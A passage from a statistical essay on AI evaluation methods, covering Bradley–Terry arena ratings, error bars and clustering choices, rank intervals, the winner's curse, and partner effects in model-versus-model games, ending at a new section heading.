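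*Close and Sort* (2026) found circles of three in 1,249 (35 per cent) of 3,600 sets of pairwise results from language-model judges. After a mathematical simplification that kept only the largest patterns in each set, circles remained in 103 of the 1,249, so many of the original circles may have been noise or small effects.

Repeating the judgments helps distinguish real inconsistency from noise. Pokharel and colleagues asked Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models to prioritise homeless households for services and emergency patients for treatment. The Llama model's choices had the fewest circles within a run, but the Qwen model's rankings changed least between runs. Averaging several runs makes a judge more reliable if it gives a different consistent ranking each time, but it doesn't remove a circle that the judge repeats in every run.

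## What do the error bars on AI arenas count as independent?

Arenas usually calculate their error bars as if every vote were independent. This is a fair assumption about votes that share a system if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the list of systems is fixed. It is less safe for votes that share a voter or a prompt, and the error bars account for those links only if the analyst groups the votes by voter or prompt.

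### From votes to ratings

Arena, previously known as Chatbot Arena and LMArena, already used the Bradley–Terry model in its original paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024). Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, spell out the calculation for Compar:IA, an arena that the French government operates:

1. Each decisive vote becomes one row of data, with a column for every system. The row has +1 for the first system, −1 for the second and 0 for the rest. The outcome is 1 if the first system wins and 0 if it loses.
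2. A logistic regression finds the strengths, β, that make the observed votes most probable.
3. Adding the same number to every strength changes no prediction, so the analyst shifts the strengths to average zero.
4. A change of scale turns each strength into a rating: 1000 + 400β / ln 10.

On this scale, a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, and a 50-point gap means a win rate of 57 per cent.

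Arenas sometimes weight votes unequally. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, note that Arena matches similarly ranked models more often. When they fit its votes, they follow the 2024 method and divide each vote's weight by its pair's share of all votes. A vote on a pair with 0.1 per cent of the votes then counts ten times as much as one on a pair with 1 per cent. LMArena says that Arena-Rank, the open-source package behind its leaderboards, has a related reweighting feature for models with fewer battles.

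If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, such weights affect only the precision of the ratings. If there are pair effects, the weights also change the ratings. In the earlier example of a cycle with 1,000, 1,000 and 100 votes, weighting each pair equally would give the three systems equal ratings again. But the pair with 100 votes would then carry a third of the total weight, which makes the ratings noisier.

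### From ratings to error bars

One way to get an interval is to bootstrap the votes rather than the systems. Zilinskas and colleagues resample the votes and refit the model 1,000 times, then take each system's interval from the spread of its refitted ratings.

Arena-Rank replaces the bootstrap with a closed-form calculation, which is one reason it runs more than 30 times as fast as the older code. LMArena's announcement doesn't give the formula. A common choice is the sandwich variance, which Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, write out for a Bradley–Terry model. In general form it is:

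V = H⁺ B H⁺, where H = Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ and B = Σ_c s_c s_cᵀ

- x is a vote's row of +1, −1 and zeros, and p is the fitted probability that the first system wins.
- H adds up the information in the votes. A vote with a nearly certain result adds little, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero.
- s_c is the sum of (y − p)x over all votes in cluster c, where y is the actual outcome.
- H⁺ is a generalised inverse, which the formula needs because votes reveal only differences in strength.

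If every vote is its own cluster, the formula allows for somewhat wrong win probabilities but still treats votes as independent. A bootstrap of single votes makes the same assumption, so the two methods give similar intervals in large samples. Larger clusters allow for dependence between votes in the same cluster.

If votes are independent, a system with n decisive votes against many opponents of similar strength has a standard error of about 2/√n in log-odds on its rating. With 10,000 votes this is 0.02, or 3.5 rating points, so the 95 per cent interval is about 7 points either way.

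### What recent evaluations resample

Other evaluations use the same model but resample or cluster by different units. In *SWE-Duel* (Minn, Sun and colleagues, 2026), coding agents hide bugs for each other to find, and the bootstrap resamples whole matches. *GraphForge* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares models on office tasks and resamples the wins, ties and losses within each pair of models.

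RankJudge tests language models as judges. Each test item contains two conversations, one with a planted flaw, and a judge "beats" the item if it correctly identifies the flaw. Tang and colleagues cluster by item, and they call the items pairs, meaning pairs of conversations rather than pairs of systems. *AmbiHTMLBench* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) asks models to rebuild document pages as HTML and resamples pages. *GenStrat* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) has models play card games in sets of two deals, with the models swapping seats in the second, and resamples these sets.

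| Evaluation | Independent unit | Number of units | What different units can share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zilinskas and colleagues | Single vote | 137,113 | Voters and prompts |
| Minn and colleagues | Match of 30 turns | 50 | The tasks each agent wrote |
| Su and colleagues | One result within a pair of models | Varies by pair | The 220 tasks |
| Tang and colleagues | Test item | 652 | The model that wrote the items |
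| Niu and colleagues | Document page | 1,113 | Five AI judges |
| Shadarevian and colleagues | Two deals with seats swapped | 20,206 | The 50 games |

The last column lists what each bootstrap or variance formula holds fixed. Whether that is a mistake depends on the claim. GenStrat's intervals are suitable for claims about the 50 games in the benchmark, but not about new games of the same kind. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that the variance in how well each model does from game to game is about a third of the variance between models, or about two thirds if the weakest model is left out. If the 50 games were a random sample, this variation would raise the standard error for a typical model from about 0.05 chips per game to between 0.07 and 0.09. The ranking is fairly stable, since removing any one game only swaps models that are close together.

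In SWE-Duel, an agent uses the same tasks against every opponent. Reviewers repaired the code in 85.1 per cent of the 1,219 turns they played, on 134 tasks. The published interval, 81.0 to 88.6 per cent, is almost twice as wide as it would be for independent turns, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between turns on the same task. The ratings, however, come from a bootstrap of matches, which treats an agent's matches against two opponents as independent even though both opponents faced the same tasks. This is reasonable if a rating describes the agent together with its fixed list of tasks, but it leaves out a source of error if the claim is about how the agent would do with newly written tasks.

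Fifty matches are also very few for a bootstrap. The agent running MiniMax-M3 won one match and lost nine. About 36 per cent of resamples will omit that win, and a system that loses every match has no finite Bradley–Terry strength. In a smaller SWE-Duel tournament that compared the software around the models, the leader's log-strength was 0.73, with an interval from −0.25 to 5.56.

GraphForge's main ratings have a similar problem with shared tasks. If a model fails to produce a usable file, it loses that task against every opponent, but the bootstrap treats these losses as independent. Su and colleagues resampled tasks jointly in a later comparison of three fine-tuned models with their common starting model, so each draw of a task included the results of all three. Joint resampling matters most for comparing the three models with one another, because they all tend to win tasks on which the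 starting model failed.

Resampling items also can't reveal an error that all items share. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote the RankJudge items and ranked second as a judge of them. When Tang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write a smaller set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed. GPT-5.5's published interval of ±65 points was calculated with the writer held fixed, so it doesn't include this shift.

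### Repeat voters and shared prompts

Arena lets visitors cast as many votes as they like, and the models change after each vote, even within the same chat. One person's taste or one conversation's topic can therefore affect votes on several pairs of models. Arena's public data includes prompts, outcomes and model names, but Moondra and colleagues point out that it doesn't identify voters. Outside researchers can cluster votes by prompt or language, but not by person.

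Zilinskas and colleagues acknowledge that their bootstrap has the same limitation. They keep only one vote per conversation, which removes one kind of repetition. They also resample whole weeks to check for changes over time, but they say this doesn't replace clustering by user.

In AmbiHTMLBench's human study, two people who judged the same comparison agreed 62 per cent of the time. People who unknowingly judged a comparison twice agreed with themselves 73 per cent of the time, based on 198 repeats. Some of the disagreement between voters therefore seems to reflect lasting taste rather than momentary noise. With 33 participants, however, no single person had much influence, and removing any one of them left the ranking of ten models unchanged.

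The effect on a system's rating depends on how many of its votes come from the same people. If voter h casts n_h votes on the system, and one person's votes on it have correlation ρ after the model accounts for the opponents, the variance grows by a factor of about:

1 + ρ × (Σ n_h² / Σ n_h − 1)

With 100 systems and random pairings, someone who casts 20 votes will judge any given system 0.4 times on average, so casual repeat voters have little effect on the error bars. Heavy voters can have a larger effect. Suppose 5,000 people each cast one vote on a system and another 100 people each cast 50 votes on it. The total is 10,000 votes, and Σ n_h² is 255,000. Even with ρ = 0.05, the variance more than doubles, and the true standard error is about 1.5 times the published one.

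Shared prompts matter more in benchmarks than in public arenas, where users keep supplying new ones. In AmbiHTMLBench, each model appears in about 1.8 comparisons per page, always with the same reconstruction of that page. If a model garbles a page, it will probably lose all its comparisons on that page. Resampling pages keeps those losses together.

### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

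Readers often treat two systems as tied if their intervals overlap. But the standard error of a difference also depends on the correlation r between the two ratings:

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Ratings are correlated for several reasons. A vote between A and B raises one rating and lowers the other, which makes the correlation more negative. Shared opponents make it more positive, because if C's rating is too low by chance, A and B both get too little credit for beating C. The correlation also depends on the choice of zero point. In a balanced round robin of N similar systems, it is −1/(N − 1) if the ratings must average zero. If the analyst instead fixes one system's rating, the error in that system's results affects all the others, and the correlation rises to 0.5.

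Suppose two ratings each have a standard error of 5 points. Their 95 per cent intervals stop overlapping when the gap between the ratings reaches 19.6 points. But the difference is already significant at 13.9 points if the ratings are uncorrelated, and at 9.8 points if their correlation, r, is 0.5. Checking for overlap is the correct test only if r is −1, as in an arena with two systems whose ratings average zero.

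GraphForge fixes the rating of its reference model, GLM-5.3, at 1667 in every resample, so the model's published interval has zero width. This doesn't mean that its performance is known exactly. Qwen3.8-Max is rated 1719 (1695 to 1742) and GPT-5.6-sol 1687 (1663 to 1711), so their intervals overlap. If the two ratings were uncorrelated, the 32-point gap would have a p-value of about 0.06. With a correlation of 0.5, as in a balanced round robin, the p-value would be about 0.008. We can't tell from the published intervals alone which p-value is right.

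An analyst can avoid the problem by recording the difference between the two ratings in every bootstrap sample. The interval for that difference accounts for the correlation between the ratings and doesn't depend on which system is the reference.

### Intervals for ranks and for the winner

Arena reports a "rank spread" for each model. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own.

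Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which is an even less strict test for a tie than whether their intervals overlap. Suppose A's interval is 1440 to 1460, B's is 1425 to 1445 and C's is 1410 to 1430. A's rank spread is 1 to 2 and C's is 2 to 3, so A and C count as tied, although A's whole interval is above C's.

Rank spreads can also be too narrow, because a rank involves comparisons with every other system. If two equally good systems have uncorrelated ratings and equal standard errors, their intervals fail to overlap only 0.6 per cent of the time. But if a system is truly tied with 50 others, its interval will fail to overlap at least one of theirs about 13 per cent of the time.

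In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) instead test each system against all the others and correct for the number of tests. A system's best possible rank is one plus the number of systems that are significantly better, and its worst is the total number of systems minus the number that are significantly worse. In simulations with tied systems, the intervals between these two ranks contained the true ranks 98 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for bootstrap intervals.

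Bootstrap rank intervals are unreliable when systems are tied, because every resample is drawn from the observed data. If five systems are equally good, each one's interval should include all five ranks. But the system that came first by luck will also tend to rank near the top in the resamples, so its interval often leaves out the lower ranks. Niu and colleagues use bootstrap rank intervals and warn that these intervals don't test every pair of models. This matters little for their top model, which leads by 52 points, but more for models that are nearly tied.

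Picking the winner creates a separate bias, because the top-rated system is more likely than the others to have been lucky. Among ten equally good systems with independent errors, the highest rating is too high by 1.54 standard errors on average. The simplest correction widens all ten intervals from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors either way, enough to cover every system at once. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes a narrower interval that corrects mainly for systems close to the top. If the winner is far ahead, this interval shrinks to the usual one. It is valid however the systems' errors are correlated, which suits arena ratings.

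This bias can matter before a model reaches the leaderboard. According to Arena's FAQ, companies test variants under codenames, and a model they choose to release can then have its score added to the leaderboard. If a company tests ten equally good variants with 10,000 votes each and publishes the best score, that score will be about 5 points too high on average. Votes collected after the choice would not have this bias.

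### How easily the top ranks change

Moondra and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues as evidence that removing fewer than 5 per cent of votes can make Arena's rankings unreliable. The effect depends on which votes are removed. If 100 similar systems have 10,000 votes each, or 500,000 votes in all, a 9.6-point lead over the runner-up is just significant at the 5 per cent level. Removing one of the leader's wins over a third system, or one of the runner-up's losses to a third system, narrows the gap by about 0.035 points, so about 280 well-chosen removals, or 0.06 per cent of all votes, would erase the lead. Removing 5 per cent of votes at random would typically change the gap by only about 1 point.

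Such fragility shows how much influence a few hundred votes can have if they come from one person or an organised group. It doesn't show that the published standard error is wrong, since votes chosen by an adversary are not a random sample.

Moondra and colleagues report that only 50 points separated the first and fiftieth models on Arena's website on 4 May 2026. They convert this gap to a win rate of 53 per cent and call the top 50 models statistically indistinguishable. The rating formula gives 57 per cent, and the lower figure comes from using e instead of 10 as the base. Even a small advantage can also be statistically clear with enough votes. If each system had 10,000 independent votes, the standard error of the difference between two ratings would be about 5 points, so a 50-point gap would be ten standard errors.

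Their stronger evidence is that the rankings depend on the voters' language. In about 89,000 Arena comparisons of 52 models, the top five models moved by 5 to 14 places on average when the ranking used votes from only one language family. Grok-4 came last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages. Some of this movement must be noise, because the analysis included groups with as few as 50 votes, far too few to rank 52 models. But grouping votes by language separated the models much more than grouping them at random did. An overall rating is therefore an average over the languages in the data, and a change in that mix could reorder the top models even with unlimited votes.

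The ranking also depends on whether the analyst adjusts for how answers look. On Compar:IA, answers with more bold text won more often. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th, and a fuller adjustment for length, formatting and language moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. A longer or better organised answer may be more useful, however, and Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that the adjusted ranking measured ability better. They recommend publishing both rankings.

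## When do the corrections themselves fail for AI systems?

With only three systems, the dyadic-robust standard error of an average is exactly zero, whatever the data. It is also zero for any number of systems if they all face a single opponent. An analyst will probably notice a zero, but other failures are easier to miss. The formula still returns a plausible number when the systems are related, are copies of one model, or were paired based on their earlier results.

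### Three or four systems

Three systems form the pairs AB, AC and BC, and any two of these share a member. The dyadic-robust estimator therefore adds up every squared residual and every product of two residuals, which gives the square of their sum. Residuals around an average sum to zero, so the estimated variance is zero. Adding explanatory variables doesn't help, because least squares also makes the residuals sum to zero when weighted by each variable.

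For a plain average in any full round robin, the same fact reduces the estimator to:

estimated variance = −(sum of e_d × e_c over all pairs d and c with no common system) / D²

D is the number of pairs, and the sum counts each combination twice. Four systems have only three such combinations: 1–2 with 3–4, 1–3 with 2–4, and 1–4 with 2–3. Suppose the residuals are +1 for 1–2 and 3–4, −1 for 1–3 and 2–4, and 0 for the other two pairs. The three products are 1, 1 and 0, so the estimated variance is −4/36, or −0.11, which has no real square root.

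With four systems, the estimate is often negative. If the six scores are independent normal noise, it is negative 35 per cent of the time. If each system also has its own effect, with the same variance as the noise, the estimate is negative one time in eight.

Tabord-Meehan describes a repair by the economists Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller that replaces negative eigenvalues of the variance matrix with zero. For a single average, this changes a negative variance to zero, so the analyst reports perfect precision. The jackknife variance estimate that Harrison and Jacho-Chávez study can't be negative, but it is also zero in this example. Each system's residuals sum to zero, so leaving out any one system doesn't change the average.

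The larger critical value from the t correction helps only a little. In Tabord-Meehan's simulated round robins of ten units, 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 63.7 per cent of the time without the correction and 67.6 per cent with it. With 25 units, they did so 86.2 and 87.7 per cent of the time. Tabord-Meehan suggests using about 150 units for most designs, even with the t correction and a further adjustment by Cameron and Miller.

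For a plain average in a full round robin, a better option is to combine the jackknife with a t distribution on N − 1 degrees of freedom. If the system effects and the noise are normal, this interval contains the population average at least 95 per cent of the time, even with three systems. The jackknife variance is, on average, at least as large as the true variance, and it varies from sample to sample like a variance estimated from N independent values. With continuous scores, the variance estimate is never exactly zero, and the t distribution's larger critical value allows for estimates close to zero.

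The critical value is 4.30 for three systems, 3.18 for four and 2.26 for ten. If three pairs score 40, 50 and 60, the jackknife standard error is 11.5 and the interval runs from about 0 to 100, which is appropriately wide given how little information three systems provide about a population.

### One common opponent

To run fewer encounters, an evaluator may pair every system with only one reference model, R. Every pair then contains R, so all pairs overlap and the estimated variance is zero regardless of the number of systems. The jackknife is undefined because deleting R deletes all the data. Tabord-Meehan's rule gives about one degree of freedom, since most systems belong to one pair and R belongs to all of them. This raises the critical value to 12.7, but the margin of error is still zero because the standard error is zero.

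When every system is scored only against the same reference model R, the data contain no information about how the scores would change with a different reference model. In the social relations model, system i's expected score against R is μ + a_i + b_R + g_iR. The partner effect b_R is the same for every system, so it can't be separated from the overall mean μ. The actor effect a_i and the pair effect g_iR appear only as a sum, so more encounters with R can't separate them.

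One solution is to limit the claim to performance against R. R is then fixed, and the ordinary standard error is valid if nothing else, such as a shared prompt, links the encounters of different systems. But the ranking may not hold against other opponents. If the effects are normal and pair effects have a quarter of the variance of actor effects, two randomly chosen systems will be in the wrong order 15 per cent of the time, however often each is compared with R. Averaging over three reference models reduces this to 9 per cent.

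*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) shows how much the opponent can matter. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues tested whether language models can reason about an opponent's intentions by having them play against computer programs. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, they used three programs of increasing sophistication. They also tried a prompt that told the model to predict its opponent's move before choosing its own.

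This prompt barely changed DeepSeek's average payoff across the three programs. But the payoff fell by 0.23 for each step up in the programs' sophistication without the prompt, and by only 0.12 with it. If these trends are straight lines, the prompt hurt DeepSeek against the simplest program and helped it against the most sophisticated one. An evaluator who used only one program could have concluded that the prompt helps or that it harms, depending on the program.

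### Related models

The dyadic-robust estimator sets the covariance between pairs AB and CD to zero, even if C is a newer version of A, a smaller model trained on A's outputs, or another product of the same developer. Harrison and Jacho-Chávez point out that any shock shared by unconnected pairs must be included in the regression's explanatory part instead of its error term.

In the earlier round robin of 20 systems, each pair had one score, and the system effects and the noise each had a variance of 1. If the systems come from five developers with four each, and the effects of two systems from the same developer have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the average is 0.71, compared with 0.45 for unrelated systems. The dyadic-robust formula would give only 0.50, even with perfect estimates of the covariances it includes, because it leaves out the covariances between pairs that share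 no system, such as AB and CD.

An analyst can instead treat the developer as the unit and allow correlation between any two pairs that involve the same developer, but this reduces the number of units from 20 to five. If the analysis covers only encounters between different developers, the estimated variance averages 30 per cent of the true variance, and with three developers it is zero again. A jackknife that leaves out one developer at a time avoids this bias but requires a larger critical value, 2.78.

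The choice of unit makes a large difference in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025). Ten models, two from each of five developers, debated policy questions and privately bet between 0 and 100 on their chance of winning. Since one side must lose, well-calibrated bets should average 50. Opening bets averaged 72.9 in 60 debates between different models and 64.1 in 60 debates between copies of the same model.

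Prasad and Nguyen tested these averages against 50 as if all 120 bets in each set were independent. They also published averages for each model, so one can calculate with the model or the developer as the unit of analysis.

| Unit | Number of units | Standard error, different models | Standard error, copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 120 | 0.72 | 1.40 |
| Model | 10 | 1.56 | 3.18 |
| Developer | 5 | 2.12 | 2.16 |

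The finding of overconfidence holds for every choice of unit. With developers as units, the 95 per cent interval for debates between different models is 67 to 79. In another test, Prasad and Nguyen told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50 per cent, and the average opening bet in debates between copies of the same model fell by 14.08 points. They appear to have used models as units in this test, since the published t statistic of 7.07 matches a paired test on the ten models' averages.

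It is less clear whether the developer is the right unit. Each developer has two models, so the formula for the intraclass correlation of pairs applies directly. It gives 0.70 for debates between different models (p = 0.04), so models from the same developer seem very similar, but it gives −0.51 for debates between copies. That negative correlation makes the developer-level standard error smaller than the model-level one for debates between copies. Five developers are too few to determine the correlation, so it is safer to report the larger of the two standard errors.

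Grouping models by developer also does not cleanly separate them. One of the two models listed under DeepSeek is a Qwen model, originally from Alibaba, that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its own R1 model. The Qwen model could be related to both companies' models.

A regression can include a variable for pairs of models from the same developer, which would capture the kind of pair effect that Bakshi and colleagues found on Arena. But that variable only covers comparisons between related models, so it doesn't account for the correlation between the scores for AB and CD when A and C are related.

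### Repeated runs counted as subjects

Sohail and colleagues compared 251 people with 2,099 language-model "participants", which were runs of four models (DeepSeek, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5). One of their games was the inspection game, in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. All participants in this game played the employee against the same program. The 67 people who played it are separate units, but the 50 runs of DeepSeek with the ordinary prompt are 50 encounters between one system and one program.

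Runs of the same model were very similar. Sohail and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to 0 for three of the four models. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek chose to work in only 1.4 per cent of rounds and changed its choice in 0.4 per cent. Most of the difference in payoff between DeepSeek's runs must therefore have come from the program's random choices. The researchers describe the variance between participants within a model and prompt as "minimal", and they interpret their analysis of individual differences only for the humans.

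The runs support claims about one model with one prompt, such as the finding that DeepSeek earned less than people did, but not claims about language models in general. In the inspection game, prompting the models to predict their opponent's move raised the average payoff per round by 7.1 for DeepSeek, 8.2 for Gemini and 9.3 for GPT-4.1. The published test treats each of the 299 runs as an observation and gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴⁵. A test on the three gains gives a p-value of 0.006, with a 95 per cent interval for the average gain from 5.5 to 10.9. The effect is still significant, but this test assumes that the three models resemble a random sample of language models.

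Counting runs as subjects also distorts effect sizes. The prompt's gains were between 5.3 and 6.3 standard deviations, while psychologists usually call 0.8 large. But these standard deviations measure the spread between runs of one model. Lowering the temperature can shrink this spread and so increase the effect size, even if the model's typical behaviour stays the same. The study's power analysis, which called for about 36 participants per group, likewise estimates how many runs are needed to measure one model, not how many models are needed.

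In rock-paper-scissors, each person faced all three programs, but each run of a model faced only one. The researchers combined three runs into one participant for their cognitive models. Grouping the runs differently made no significant difference to the estimates, as expected if a model's runs are interchangeable. Regrouping blocks played by different people, however, would mix up their individual habits.

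One of the study's analyses uses groups rather than runs as its units. Across eight groups, the humans and seven combinations of model and prompt, those that switched choices more often earned more (r = 0.735, p = 0.038). The 95 per cent interval for this correlation is wide, from 0.06 to 0.95, but it is probably still too narrow because three of the models appear twice, once with each prompt.

The simplest remedy is to average the runs of each system, then analyse the averages. Aronow and colleagues give similar advice for repeated observations of countries, where the number of countries matters more than the number of years.

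### Pairing that depends on results

Harrison and Jacho-Chávez take the record of who met whom as given and do not analyse the process that produced it. This is reasonable for a round robin or a random schedule. But in a Swiss-style tournament, organisers match systems with similar records, so the schedule contains information about earlier results.

Suppose four equally good systems play A–B and C–D in the first round, and then the two winners meet and the two losers meet. If A meets C in the second round, they either both won or both lost their first matches. Given the schedule, the results of A–B and C–D are therefore perfectly correlated, even though the matches have no system in common. If A meets D instead, the correlation is −1. The dyadic-robust estimator sets the covariance to zero in both cases.

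Such a schedule also biases simple win rates. Suppose A and C are the stronger systems. Each beats B or D 80 per cent of the time, and A beats C half the time. Under the Swiss rule, A wins 60 per cent of its second-round matches. If organisers chose its opponent at random from C and D, it would win 65 per cent.

A Bradley–Terry model avoids this bias by adjusting for the strength of the opponents. If the schedule depends only on results in the data, the likelihood is also the same as for a fixed schedule. But this protection requires the model to be correct. If there are pair effects, the estimated strengths depend on which pairs met, and the Swiss rule selects those pairs by luck as well as strength.

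Prasad and Nguyen used a schedule of this kind for the debates between different models. The first debates followed a fixed plan in which each model argued each side at least once and faced models from other families. Later rounds matched models with similar win-loss records and also took their confidence into account. The final debates evened out the totals, so that each model took part in 11 to 13 debates.

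A jury of six AI judges decided the winners. The judges often disagreed, and the same debate could receive different verdicts on different occasions. The side opposing the motion also won about 70 per cent of the time. Much of the information used for matching therefore reflected noise or the side a model argued, and Prasad and Nguyen say they can't establish which model really won a given debate.

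This probably has little effect on the finding of overconfidence, though a ranking of the models by wins would be much more vulnerable to it. The models placed their opening bets before they saw their opponent's arguments, and each model had nearly the same weight in the average. The models were also overconfident in the debates between copies, which involved no matching on results. Average bets rose by a similar amount during both kinds of debate, from 72.9 to 83.3 between different models and from 64.1 to 75.2 between copies.

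If the pairing rule is known, an analyst can use a fitted model to simulate the whole tournament many times, including the choice of opponents, and recalculate the estimates each time. The spread of these estimates then includes the effect of the schedule. The simulation is only as accurate as the fitted model, and it works only if the organisers recorded every result that influenced a pairing.

### Are the tested models a sample of anything?

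There is a strong case for treating a list of leading models as fixed. The list may include nearly all of them, so there may be no larger group for it to represent. For someone choosing between two named models, the population standard error may also hide a clear difference, because it includes variation that is irrelevant to the choice.

However, researchers often draw conclusions about models they didn't test. Prasad and Nguyen tested ten models but conclude that language models can't accurately assess themselves in debates. Those ten date from early 2025 or before, and newer models have since replaced them, so most readers can use the result only to predict how other models will behave.

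A prediction interval for a new model includes the variation between models, which an interval for the fixed list leaves out. If the ten models were a random sample from a normal population, the 95 per cent prediction interval for a new model's average over 12 opening bets would run from 61 to 85 against different models and from 40 to 88 against its own copy. Models are therefore overconfident on average in both settings, but a particular new model might not be when it debates its copy. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the ten, bet only 43 on average against its copy.

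Even this interval assumes that new models resemble the old ones, which may be false. In Sohail and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors games, DeepSeek's payoff fell as the programs became more sophisticated, while GPT-5's rose. A sample of models like DeepSeek would not have predicted GPT-5's result, and a larger sample of the same kind would only have made the wrong prediction look more precise. The uncertainty in a general claim about language models is therefore probably larger than the population standard error.

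## In AI interactions, how much depends on the partner?

A model's average score in a game, negotiation or conversation depends partly on which partners it met. Several experiments from 2026 gave AI systems more than one partner, and in some, changing the partner almost completely changed a model's behaviour. None of these studies fitted the social relations model, but their published tables allow estimates of some of its parts.

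### Cooperation rates from different partners

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 language models on 38 games, ten of which measure cooperation. The best known of these is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Most games lasted ten rounds, and both players saw the full history. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent of rounds for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

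These two models faced different sets of partners. GPT-5 Nano was one of 16 mostly cheaper models that played each other, copies of themselves and a set of scripted opponents, with five trials per combination. Opus was one of nine frontier models that played only the scripts, once per combination. The scripts included always cooperating, always defecting and tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move.

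The response rates that Affonso reports show how much this can matter. Claude Haiku 4.5 was in the cross-play group.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after its partner cooperated | 92.8% | 68.5% |
| Cooperates after its partner defected | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Share of partners' moves that were cooperative | 72% | 50% |
| Overall cooperation | 71.5% | 39.8% |

If Haiku had kept its own response rates but its partners had cooperated as often as Opus's did, it would have cooperated in about 52 per cent of rounds. That would close 40 per cent of the gap between the two models. The estimate is rough because some partners were reacting to Haiku, and its defections made them defect more. Affonso interprets the gap as a sign that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative, but differences between the two groups of partners could explain part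 of it.

Comparisons between developers have the same problem. Four of the six Anthropic models were paired only with scripts, compared with three of the eight from OpenAI and two of the six from Google. The difference between the extremes is too large for partners alone to explain, since GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1 per cent of the time even after its partner had cooperated.

Affonso's methods section describes Wilson intervals, which are designed for the proportion of successes in independent yes-or-no trials with the same chance of success. The intervals in the published table instead match those calculated from the standard error of an average. For Opus, 72 trials give an interval of 64 to 79 per cent. Both methods treat trials as independent, even if they share a partner or a game.

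Opus's interval is probably too wide for the fixed list of scripts, because much of the 34-point standard deviation must come from differences between scripts, which would be the same in a repeat of the experiment. Intervals of this kind are too narrow for claims about partners in general. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for example, has 549 trials and a standard error of 1.5 points. If a fifth of the variance came from the partner's identity, and the trials were split evenly among 30 partners, the standard error would be 3.2 points.

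### What the cross-play matrix would allow

Affonso has also published a matrix of the 16 models' cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma. It covers all 120 pairs, or 240 directed rates, plus self-play. An analyst could use it to estimate each model's actor and partner effects and the correlation between them. The five trials per pair would help separate pair effects from noise. Affonso doesn't report these estimates.

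The paper describes the drop in cooperation with defecting partners as an interaction effect. In the social relations model, the drop is a partner effect if a defector lowers every system's cooperation by the same amount, and a pair effect to the extent that some systems react more than others. The response rates suggest that both are present. Haiku's cooperation falls by 63 percentage points after a defection and GPT-5 Nano's by only one, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B cooperates more after a defection (22.2 per cent) than after cooperation (14.3 per cent).

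### When one partner changes everything

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) ran 50-round games between four models: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. In the prisoner's dilemma, with a prompt that asked only for an action, the three larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves and with each other. When paired with Llama-3-8B, which almost always defects, all three defected too.

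The paper's main score is the distance between the frequencies of the two players' actions and the nearest Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. In this game the distance is 0 if both always defect and 2 if both always cooperate. It was 2.00 for every pairing of larger models and 0.07 to 0.09 for every pairing with Llama-3-8B. Because the score describes the pair as a whole, it usually doesn't show which player cooperated. But at a distance of 0.09, neither player can have cooperated in more than about 6 per cent of rounds on average.

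The result was the same in all ten runs of each pairing, but it is specific to one defecting model, Llama-3-8B, and to the prompt used. In self-play, replacing the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square" reduced the larger models' cooperation from 100 per cent to between 36 and 52 per cent. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos didn't repeat the cross-play with neutral labels. Asking the models to reason step by step also weakened both the cooperation between larger models and the effect of the defector.

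The player's position also mattered. In a game where the players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, 11 of the 12 ordered pairings mostly chose the outcome that favoured player A, whichever model played that role. That option was also listed first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of position from the effect of listing order. In matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, player A gained up to 64 points over 50 rounds even though the distance from equilibrium was close to zero. A model of these payoffs would need a term for position, like the one for answer order in a contest.

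A partner can also induce errors. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, each pairing negotiated over 600 items. For 200 of these, no price was acceptable to both sides, so any deal meant a loss for at least one side. Sellers accepted a loss in 5.0 per cent of these negotiations when the buyer was OpenAI's o3, and in at most 0.4 per cent with any other buyer.

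Sellers differed widely around this average. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 accepted a loss in 11.5 per cent of cases and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 9.5 per cent, while a copy of o3 never did. GPT-4.1's average over all five buyers was 2.3 per cent, a fifth of 11.5, so it made no such error with the other four, including its own copy. The same calculation gives the same result for Gemini-2.5-Flash. An evaluator who left out o3 would have recorded no such errors for either model. The paper links the errors to o3's aggressive opening offers, but it didn't vary those offers to test the explanation.

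### Influence in conversation

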